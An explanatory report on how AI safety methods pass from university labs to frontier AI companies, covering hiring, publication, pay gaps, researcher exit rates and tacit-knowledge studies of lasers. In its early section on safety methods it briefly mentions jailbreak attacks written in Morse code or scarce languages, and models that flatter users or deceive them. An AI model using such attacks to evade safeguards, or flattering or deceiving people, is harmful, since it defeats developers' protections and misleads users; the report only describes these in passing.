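# How AI safety methods move from universities to frontier labs through people

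## Frontier labs, universities and the routes between them

University researchers develop some of the techniques that AI companies use to keep their models from causing harm, and those techniques reach the companies by several routes. A company's engineers can read a paper and rebuild the method from it. The company can also hire the professor who thought of the method or the doctoral student who ran the experiments, or buy the work from a startup that academics founded. Companies also give universities money, computing power and access to their models. Which route matters most is a practical question for anyone who funds safety research, and the answer also affects what universities lose when their people leave.

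### Frontier labs and safety methods

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a related term, "frontier model", as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The act calls a developer of such models "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, because the computing power behind notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing about fivefold a year, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The act therefore requires California's Department of Technology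 to reconsider the definitions annually. A definition relative to the best current models avoids this problem but is less precise about which companies qualify.

A safety method is a technique for making a model behave as intended, or for testing, explaining or monitoring what it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists 17 kinds of technical safeguard. Its main example from training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. The raters' approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and one known result is a model that flatters its user.

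Testers often write adversarial attacks, which are requests designed to make a model break its developer's rules. Harmful requests have worked when written in Morse code or in a language that is scarce in the training data. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train their models on such attacks so that the models learn to refuse them, and attackers then look for new ones.

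Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. Researchers examine these for signs that the model is deceiving its user, for instance, instead of relying only on the text it produces. Bengio and colleagues judge that current interpretability techniques are not robust or reliable.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a company uses, or how. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The Californian act requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. They may include it in the system card, the document published with a model to describe its tests and safety measures. The report must include details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. Developers need not disclose where a safeguard came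 from, and they may black out trade secrets. The public record of how labs use universities' ideas is therefore patchy, which limits what anyone can prove about the routes between the two.

### What a university lab has and lacks

A university lab is usually a professor with a handful of doctoral students and perhaps a few postdoctoral researchers. Its first asset is its students, who learn research by doing it and whom companies want to hire. Its second is a freer choice of topic. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes academic research as more diverse than industrial research. Chesterman and Loy's *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that corporate safety research leans towards pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, while problems that appear in use, such as bias, are less likely to get support.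 Its third asset is open publication. Academics' careers depend on publishing, so anyone, including competitors, can read their results.

The freedom has limits because, as Allen and Taufer point out, a professor whose promotion depends on grants may study what funders will pay for. Grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new awards on about the same total budget as before, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

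University labs lack the largest models and the computing power to train them. AI researchers measure that power in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. That year, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research institute Epoch AI could not identify one from academia. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* found that, in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups. About 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the review that Bengio chairs, found that unequal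 access to computing was most apparent between large AI companies and academic labs.

Public programmes and companies fill part of the gap. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that shares computing among researchers, supported about 900 research and teaching teams in its first two and a half years. However, wealthier universities benefit most from shared machines. Allen and Taufer report that the top research tier of American universities supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, lists programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that give outside researchers access to their models. This access lets academics query a company's model but does not supply the chips to train a comparable one.

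As a result, universities and companies have divided safety research between them in a way that neither planned. A university group can devise a method and try it on a small model or one that anyone can download. In most cases, only the company can find out whether the method still works on the most capable models, and only if somebody there decides to spend computing power on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economics paper, models a lab that divides its chips among customers, stronger models and safety work, so that each chip given to safety is taken from the other two. Its reference case gives 5% to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but the competition for chips is real, and a method without an advocate inside the company may wait a long time to be tested.

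### The channels

A channel is a route by which knowledge gets from a university to a company. Ponomariov and Boardman (2012), in *Organizational Behavior and Human Resources Management for Public to Private Knowledge Transfer*, a review for the OECD, sorted the routes between universities and industry in general into ten kinds. For safety methods and frontier labs seven matter most:

- Papers pass on the idea, the results, and the procedure as far as the authors wrote it down.
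- Released code and data give a company's engineers a working version that they can run and change.
- Hiring brings in a person for good, along with that person's skills, unfinished projects and views on which questions deserve work.
- Leave and dual affiliation give a company a professor's judgement while the university keeps the professor on its staff. Leave is a period, often up to two years, in which the professor works elsewhere and keeps the university post; dual affiliation means holding the post and a company job at the same time.
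- Doctoral internships and fellowships bring a student's labour and recent training to a company's questions for a few months, and give the company a close look at a possible recruit.
- Startups turn a method into a product or service that developers can buy.
- Company grants send money to academics who work on problems the company cares about, and the results usually come back as papers.

Consulting, in which an academic sells advice by the day, and part-time posts lie somewhere between hiring and dual affiliation.

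Readers can learn less from publications than they might expect. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 11 years of papers from five leading AI conferences and found that 27% used open datasets but came without code. An engineer who wants to use one of those methods has to rebuild it from the description. The study also suggests that companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If so, publication benefits labs more than universities, because companies can read whatever academics publish but share less of what they learn themselves.

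In practice the channels overlap. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers both the grant channel and the paper channel. It lists research awards and joint centres with the University of Southern California and MIT as ways to foster academic work on alignment, and notes that Amazon borrows from what academics present at safety conferences.

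Fellowships combine training, publication and recruitment even more closely. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that is open to people regardless of previous experience. Fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces outside the company, and aim to produce a public output such as a paper, as over 80% of earlier fellows did. They get close mentorship from the company's researchers and, according to Anthropic, about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, offers a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gives each fellow a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget. If a fellow writes a paper, learns how the company works and then takes a job there, all within a year, it is hard to tell later which of these three channels moved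 the method.

### Papers or people

The distinction behind these channels is between what an author can write down and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder uses but has not written down. Others usually learn it by working with the holder. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes the economic consequence that an expert must be directly involved in passing such knowledge on to a novice. A carrier is a person who takes a method, or the question behind it, from a university into a company.

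How a foundation or government office should spend a fixed budget for safety research depends on whether papers or people carry methods to the labs. If papers do, it should fund research grants, computing time and the release of usable code, and it need not care much where the researchers work afterwards. If people do, it should fund training and expect trainees to leave, because that is how the methods reach the labs. Many grants pay for both, since a doctoral student produces papers and then graduates. But a graduate who joins OpenAI and stops publishing is a loss if papers carry the methods, and may be the programme's best result if people do. Who benefits also differs, because every lab can read a paper but only one lab gets the recruit.

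The claim that methods reach frontier labs mainly through hiring rather than publication needs testing. Older evidence mostly points the other way, though it was gathered before frontier labs existed in their present form. According to Ponomariov and Boardman, firms in science-based industries were surveyed about the routes that mattered to them. They rated publications, conferences, informal contact, joint research and consulting high, hiring recent graduates in the middle, and exchanges of personnel low.

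Those rankings are a reason to be cautious about the first claim, but they cannot refute it. They record what firms believed was important, averaged over many industries, and Ponomariov and Boardman warn that the order varies by sector. A later OECD report, *University-Industry Collaboration*, examines that variation across fields and industries. The list also has no separate entry for an established professor who moves to a company permanently, which is the case that matters most for frontier labs. According to the review's summary, firms most value the channels with the most personal contact, yet publications, which need the least, share the top rating. The reviewers also argue that a company usually needs some help from a finding's creator before it can use the finding, which would make a paper and a conversation with its author two parts of one transfer.

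In AI safety, the claim that methods move through people has to be tested on particular methods. A method that a lab took up only when its author arrived supports the claim, and one that a lab adopted from the paper alone counts against it. Cases in which the lab read the paper first and hired the author later are harder to interpret, because the hire may have made the method work or may only have rewarded a transfer that had already happened.

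The second claim is that universities lose teaching and supervision in the transfer. Professors and their students can still use a method after it is published, but a professor who takes it to a company stops some or all of their teaching and supervising. The two claims are connected because the more the transfer depends on people, the more the universities they leave can be expected to lose. The size of the loss depends on how many people go and whether they come back.

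Academics disagree about how much company hiring harms universities. Sternlicht (2025) interviewed professors and department chairs at four American universities for the *Fortune* article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*. Some feared that company offers drain the departments that train the next generation of researchers, while others saw a thriving academic sector inside a booming labour market. Chesterman and Loy worry less about staff numbers than about whether academics can still inspect and reproduce the systems that companies build. If they can't, universities risk becoming consumers of those systems and losing their standing as independent judges of them.

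That worry also shows why the second claim is hard to test. Chesterman and Loy trace the decline to the concentration of data and computing power in companies and to the movement of talent, and a department with four GPUs per researcher would struggle to examine a frontier model even if nobody had left. Any estimate of what a university lost through departures therefore has to subtract what it would have lost anyway from the shortage of chips and grants.

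## How many researchers leave universities for AI companies, and on what terms

American job records give the firmest count of how many AI researchers leave universities and how many stay away. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked where about 42,000 AI researchers worked from 2001 to 2021, what they earned, and how much they published and patented. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys or on the affiliations printed on papers. Affiliations can't track researchers who join a company and stop publishing, but payroll records still show where they work.

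### Matching papers to payrolls

Akcigit and colleagues took their sample of authors from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications that lists names and institutions but not dates of birth or home addresses. They had to find the same people in the US Census Bureau's employment records, which draw on state unemployment insurance systems and cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs.

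To identify each author, they first searched for everyone with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, which often produced several candidates. They then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. The procedure matched 63% of author–paper pairs, and 81% of papers had at least one matched author. It tends to miss people who live far from the institution they list.

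The study counts an author as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and data science. Safety is not one of the seven, so the study cannot separate safety researchers from other AI researchers.

A person counts as being in academia if their best-paid job is at a university, college or similar school, and in industry if it is anywhere else, so a hospital counts as industry, like Google. A person counts as a researcher once they publish a first paper. The academic group therefore includes doctoral students on a university payroll, and some of the "exits" are students who graduated and took a job.

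### The yearly exit rate

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between about 2000 and 2020, the number of academic AI researchers in the sample roughly tripled, from about 3,800 to about 12,000, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500.

The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Applied to 12,000 people, 3.4% is about 400 a year. This is a rough figure, because the 12,000 includes everyone who held a university job at some point in the period and the matching missed many others. It suggests that several hundred researchers a year make this move across the United States. They go to employers of every kind, including a few frontier labs.

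Most of those who leave are young. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, while among older researchers it reached only 1.1%. After 2017, the yearly rate at which these younger researchers moved to large, established firms (those more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in 2017, because it gives an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power.

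The explanation is plausible, but the definition of an established firm makes it harder to apply to frontier labs. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are too young to count as established. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so part of the rise may have come only from Google being reclassified as established.

About 70% of the researchers who left were still in industry within five years. Some of the others may have been professors on leave, because these records count professors as having left if their main pay comes from a company. Movement in both directions may be more common among senior people. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of distinguished computer scientists' careers, which found that they increasingly move back and forth between universities and companies.

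### Pay, second jobs and permission to publish

The gap in top pay has grown much faster in AI than in science generally. Akcigit and colleagues report earnings in 2015 dollars and, to protect confidentiality, give each percentile as an average over the 11 people around it.

| Group | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | $301,000 | $392,000 |
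| AI researchers, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |
| All scientists, top 1% | $835,100 | $1,254,000 | $398,900 | $528,600 |

For AI researchers in the top 1%, the pay gap between universities and industry grew roughly fivefold, from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. Among all scientists the same gap grew by about two-thirds. The second row may be closer to the choice an ordinary successful professor faces. At that level, university pay rose by 1% in twenty years, while industry pay more than doubled. The industry figures are probably too low, because they count wages, exercised stock options and vested shares but not unexercised options or any gains on shares.

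Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues attribute much of this to the growing number of doctoral students and adjunct teachers in the group, so professors' pay did not necessarily fall by that much.

Researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than comparable researchers who moved to another university. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%. Press reports describe much larger sums. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives the example of one researcher whom Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years. That researcher had co-founded a startup, so the offer is a poor guide to what a lab would pay an assistant professor.

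Some academics earn money from companies without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their earnings that came from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. University employees as a whole hold second jobs slightly more often, at 12.8%, but their rate barely changed. These figures are likely to be undercounts because they come from unemployment insurance records, which do not cover consulting fees paid to contractors.

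Academics disagree about whether companies still allow dual appointments for their most sought-after recruits. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, many leading labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group FAIR, let established academics keep a university post at least part-time so that they could go on teaching and supervising. Some professors see no change since then, but Bari, of New York University, thinks dual appointments have declined and blames the competition for talent. The Census figures cannot settle the disagreement because they end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

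Researchers also care about whether they may publish. Sanders and Schneier's essay, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. The best-funded labs can afford the higher salaries needed to hire researchers without letting them publish.

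### Papers and patents after a move

To measure how a move affects a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues ran an event study, which lines people up by the year they moved and compares the years before with the years after. They compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved between universities, rather than with those who stayed, because people who change jobs differ from people who don't. They also limited comparisons to people of the same age and field, observed in the same year.

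The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, which left three years of data on either side. Akcigit and colleagues dropped the year before each move, when a person may already be looking for a job and working less. They also required four years in academia before a move to industry and four years outside academia, starting with the year of the move. The comparison therefore excludes a professor who spent two years on leave at a company and then went back.

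By the third year after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in step with that of researchers who moved between universities. (The paper gives 65%, 64% and 63% in different places; the underlying estimate is just under 65%.) At that rate, a researcher who would have written four papers a year at another university would write 1.4 in industry.

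The yearly estimates imply that this researcher publishes about 3.0 papers in the year of the move, then 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 in the following three years. That makes about 8 papers over the four years instead of 16, an average loss of about half. The 65% loss applies only to the final year. The fall is gradual presumably in part because work begun at the university is still coming out.

Patents rose by a larger percentage than papers fell, but by a much smaller number. The 530% increase took the average researcher from 0.06 patents a year before the move, or one every 17 years, to about 0.38, or one every two and a half years or so. Papers fell from 2.09 a year to about 0.74. On these figures, researchers who move publish about four fewer papers for every additional patent.

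The estimate for patents is also far less precise than the one for papers, because patents were already rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly twice as many patents to roughly 18 times as many, while the interval for papers runs from a fall of about 57% to one of about 71%. The data firmly support both a drop in papers and a rise in patents, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

Before they moved, the researchers who later joined industry published 2.09 papers a year, against 3.39 for those who later changed universities. This gap does not invalidate the result, because an event study compares changes rather than levels, and the two groups' output had followed similar trends beforehand. But an unmeasured difference, such as a weaker attachment to academic publishing among those who joined industry, could have widened the gap anyway.

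The fall in papers means that when one lab hires a researcher, other labs have less of that person's work to read. But the figure covers AI as a whole, and safety may be an exception. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that the research companies still publish tends to concern safety more than the capabilities of their best models. If so, safety researchers who move may keep publishing more than their colleagues in other parts of AI, though no study has measured this.

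### "Six times" and "100 times"

The press has reported two seemingly incompatible figures, that young AI researchers are six times as likely as older ones to leave academia and that they are 100 times as likely.

The first figure, from Akcigit and colleagues, is the ratio of the observed yearly rate for everyone under 40 to the rate for everyone aged 40 or over, whatever their record. In 2021, those rates were 6.6% and 1.1%.

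The second figure appears in Sanders and Schneier's essay, which takes it from a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues. The paper compares two narrow groups, and found that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers ten years into their careers with an average number of citations. The figure comes from a statistical model fitted to data from nearly seven million papers, not from a count of people who left.

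A ratio of 100 is possible only if the model puts the yearly chance of leaving for ten-year veterans with average citations below 1%, because 100 times a higher rate would exceed 100%. The ratio could therefore be this large even if most of the young, highly cited researchers stayed. It is reasonable evidence that companies target highly cited people early in their careers. The 6.6% figure is a better guide to the proportion of its young staff a department will lose, though that figure includes graduating students.

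The studies also seem to differ on who leaves. In the event study, researchers who went to industry had published less than those who changed universities. This could still be consistent with companies preferring highly cited researchers, because a few influential papers can bring more citations than many ordinary ones.

### Departures since 2021

The shift to industry is larger among new PhDs than among established academics. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and 41.6% stayed in academia. Zhao and colleagues, who quote these figures, give 70.7% and 20.0% for 2022. These shares describe first jobs, not departures of existing staff, but they mean that universities now keep about one in five of the new AI PhDs from whom they would hire their next professors.

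The only counts of professors at AI companies in 2026 come from journalists. The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to TuttoTech, which adds that observers consider the number too low. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Atlantic article, describes the figure as a rough tally of at least 80. Because it counts people who work at these companies now, whenever they left their universities, it can't be compared with a yearly exit rate or used to tell whether departures are speeding up.

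A list compiled by The Information, a technology news site, does cover 2026. It reached Chinese readers through 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, which names four academics:

- Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, joined Meta's superintelligence lab in July. It was unclear whether he would go on teaching or take full leave.
- Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also joined Meta in July.
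- Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July. The article places him at the University of Virginia, but he is probably the theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland whom The Atlantic mentions.
- Rahul Jain, of the University of Southern California, went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave.

Four names from a list of prominent people are too few to show a trend, but Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply this year. He also expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay in industry when the leave ends, because it would be hard to give up a company's computing resources and return to supervising students with very little equipment. His prediction goes a little beyond the Census data, in which about 70% of leavers were still in industry within five years, but it concerns people who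 officially intend to return.

The companies are also hiring outside computer science. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review, reports that since May Google and Anthropic have hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. TuttoTech mentions a philosopher at Anthropic from the University of Texas at Austin, and specialists in black holes and string theory at OpenAI. Such hires would add to a count of departing professors but would not necessarily bring a safety method to the companies.

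None of the published lists sorts people by the job they went to do, so it is impossible to tell from them how many of the 2026 moves were into safety work. A researcher hired to train or test models may also spend much of their time on safety without a job title that reflects it. A usable count would need each person's team and a description of their work, and companies rarely publish either.

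## What a hired researcher brings that a paper does not

A count of departures cannot show whether the people who leave take knowledge with them that a company could not have got from reading their papers. The argument that they do rests on tacit knowledge, which the sociologist Harry Collins has studied among physicists since 1970. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) uses the term for know-how that scientists have not set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions, and also for know-how that they could not. A fuller paper would include the first kind, which would give a company less reason to hire the author. The second kind is harder to obtain, because the author could not write it down even if asked.

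### What a method paper leaves out

A paper on a safety method mostly describes the version that worked. Suppose a university group trains a small open model on thousands of adversarial attacks and reports that the attack success rate fell from 40% to 5%. An engineer at a frontier lab reads the paper and wants the same result from a model hundreds of times larger. Such gaps between what a paper describes and what a lab needs are common.

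The group probably tried several recipes before this one. Perhaps an early mixture contained too few harmless requests, and the model learned to refuse almost everything. If the paper leaves that attempt out, the engineer may well repeat the mistake, using much more computing power.

A paper will list settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training shifts the model. It probably won't explain how much each setting matters. Some can vary tenfold without harm, while a small change in another ruins the run. A larger model may need different values, and an engineer has to guess which to adjust first.

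It is even harder to write down how to judge whether a result is real. An attack success rate of 5% may mean that the model has learned to recognize harmful requests, or that it has learned the style of these particular attacks and would fail against new ones. Someone who has run the experiment fifty times has seen false successes and knows which extra tests expose them.

If the company hires that person, the engineers might run the method and see it fail. The newcomer would look at the output, recognize the failure from an earlier attempt and change one setting, without anyone having to know beforehand which question to ask. After seeing this several times, the engineers would begin to spot the same signs themselves, and after some months they would no longer need the newcomer for this method.

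### Copying a laser from published descriptions

The classic evidence for this account is Collins (1974). *The TEA Set* followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Other groups had not got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electricity that powers the laser tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser's axis. The device was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000 for the equipment, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

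In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so the case suited his purpose because success was unmistakable.

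Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser he was studying from written sources alone. Several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles, and about 13 new papers citing the original were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins traced 12 transfers of know-how between laboratories. In four of them, somebody spent a long period at the source laboratory, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. The other eight needed only visits and telephone calls, so the study is stronger evidence for personal contact than for hiring.

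In a 2021 interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the written sources did not convey. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. A builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The laser would then not fire, because the long lead had too much inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. Builders who had visited a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

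Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which wasn't true. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 here.

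Even the people who had built the laser did not fully understand it. One admitted to having four contradictory theories of how it worked. Visitors therefore often went home, failed, and had to visit or telephone again. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

Two respondents tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. If the same holds in AI, a company that wants a method needs someone who has made it work. That may be the doctoral student who ran the experiments rather than the professor whose name is attached to them.

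Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Laboratories that welcomed visitors answered questions but volunteered nothing. Small university groups worried that better-equipped laboratories would use their ideas to get ahead of them. A professor with four GPUs might have the same fear. The one British laboratory that helped others freely was so far ahead that it had little to lose.

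Collins does not claim that the case is typical. He chose a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he accepts that a laboratory could in principle succeed from published sources. Better documents appeared later, including an article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group that planned to follow the article still telephoned its authors first to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

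### What else comes with the person

In his 2001 article, Collins sorted what people learn from each other in the laboratory into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge is what the author prefers to keep back or the journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience means that the author doesn't realize what the newcomer needs to be told, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. The capacitor's position is an example.
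- Ostensive knowledge is what a person can convey by pointing or demonstrating but not by words or pictures.
- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that the author has without knowing that it matters, and that a visitor picks up without noticing.
- Uncognized knowledge is like the ability to speak one's native language correctly, which people have without knowing how they do it.

The same article describes a case in which personal contact built trust before it passed on any skill. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when struck, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million at room temperature. Western groups interested in sapphire for gravitational-wave detector mirrors never measured more than about 50 million, and some doubted the Russian figure.

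In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but a few days of watching the Russians work in Moscow convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian result was genuine. The group kept trying through months of failure, including three weeks spent hanging one crystal in 20 different ways. The Russian physicist returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group got a reading of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

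When a lab tries a university's safety method and fails, it has to decide whether to try again. Its chips are scarce, and engineers who know and trust the method's author have more reason to use them on a second attempt. This trust may be the most useful thing a hired researcher brings in the first few months, though it can also keep a team on a method that does not work.

A recruit also brings contacts. Of the 12 transfers of laser know-how, 11 grew out of an earlier connection. In one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. Members of the Scottish laboratory got help from Americans who had earned doctorates in the same research group, under the same supervisor, eight or ten years before. A newly hired professor can similarly call on former students and co-authors, some of whom may follow the professor to the company.

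Finally, the recruit has a view of which questions are worth working on. Kim and Marschke (2007), in *How Much U.S. Technological Innovation Begins in Universities?*, explain why a company may not get this from its reading. At first only the discoverers know a new finding, and if it is far from what people already know, others may not see how it connects with their own work. A company's engineers may therefore read a paper on a new kind of model failure without realizing that it concerns their own product, until a colleague who has spent five years on the problem tells them.

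### What managers and professors report

A few cases from physics cannot show how often companies need such help. One way to find out is to ask them. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, drew on a 1994 survey of industrial research in American manufacturing. The most important channels from universities and government laboratories included published papers and reports, public conferences, informal exchange of information, and consulting. According to Nelson (2009), in *Measuring knowledge spillovers*, publications came out as the dominant channel. (This is Andrew Nelson, not the Richard Nelson who worked on the survey analysis.)

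INFORMS, the journal's publisher, announced the results in *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002) and reported that nearly 1,500 companies responded. In 26 of the 34 industries, at least half of the respondents rated at least one field of public research moderately important or higher. Industry drew on computer science more widely than on any other field except materials science.

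However, universities were rarely the main source of ideas for new projects. About 90% of respondents named customers as a source, and 74% named their own manufacturing operations. A safety problem that no customer has complained about would not reach a company through either source, which somewhat supports the idea that a recruit's choice of questions matters.

Agrawal and Henderson (2002), in *Putting Patents in Context*, studied the university side of the transfer, in MIT's mechanical and electrical engineering departments. Most professors estimated that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that left their labs, and a majority had never patented anything. Nelson reports from the same study that the professors considered publications about two and a half times as important as patents.

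These two estimates suggest that if patents account for at most 10% of the knowledge and publications for two and a half times as much, publications account for at most 25%. That leaves at least 65% for every other route, such as consulting, conversation, joint research, shared supervision of students, and hiring. These figures are approximate because they assume that the professors had shares in mind when they compared importance.

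The professors' and managers' answers are compatible, because managers can rate publications above any other single channel even if the channels that need a person carry more in total. Several of those channels let the academic stay at the university. For example, a professor who consults for a company one day a week can look at a failed run and suggest a change.

### What happens to companies' research

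Economists have also measured how companies respond when the supply of university science changes. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) followed 3,372 publicly traded American firms from 1986 to 2015. They estimated how much university science was relevant to each firm, in the form of papers, people and inventions. For papers, they counted publications in the scientific subfields where the firm itself published; for people, doctoral dissertations whose abstracts resembled those of the firm's patents; and for inventions, university patents in the firm's technical areas.

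Promising technologies attract universities and companies at the same time, so a simple correlation would mislead. Arora and colleagues instead used changes in university science that came from congressional politics and had nothing to do with technology. The party balance of the subcommittees that set federal agencies' budgets affects how much each agency spends on research. Agencies fund different fields, and firms depend on different fields, so a change in a subcommittee's membership alters the science relevant to some firms more than to others.

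| Rise of one standard deviation in | Firm's patents | Firm's publications | Scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant doctoral dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Arora and colleagues conclude that established firms benefit from university science when it reaches them through trained people, and hardly at all from the papers themselves. University patents reduce a firm's own research and its profits, perhaps because startups use the patented inventions to compete with the firm.

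The percentages are misleadingly large. A standard deviation, which measures how widely firms differ, is about 9,700 relevant dissertations here, so a rise of that size would take an average firm from about 6,400 to about 16,100, or two and a half times as many. The 53% is also a straight-line projection from the effect of a small change. Following the estimated curve instead gives about 38%, and the fall associated with university patents shrinks from 51% to about 25%. A 10% increase in relevant dissertations, which is closer to what a funder could bring about, would raise a firm's patents by about 3%.

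The study counts the graduates who wrote dissertations close to a firm's work but does not observe which of them the firm hired. It matches people to firms by the text of abstracts but matches papers only by broad subfield, which could make papers look less useful than they are. Arora and colleagues tested this by sorting dissertations into subfields too and got similar results. They found some benefit from papers in the life sciences, and larger benefits from PhDs among firms at the technological frontier. The sample excludes privately held companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have been.

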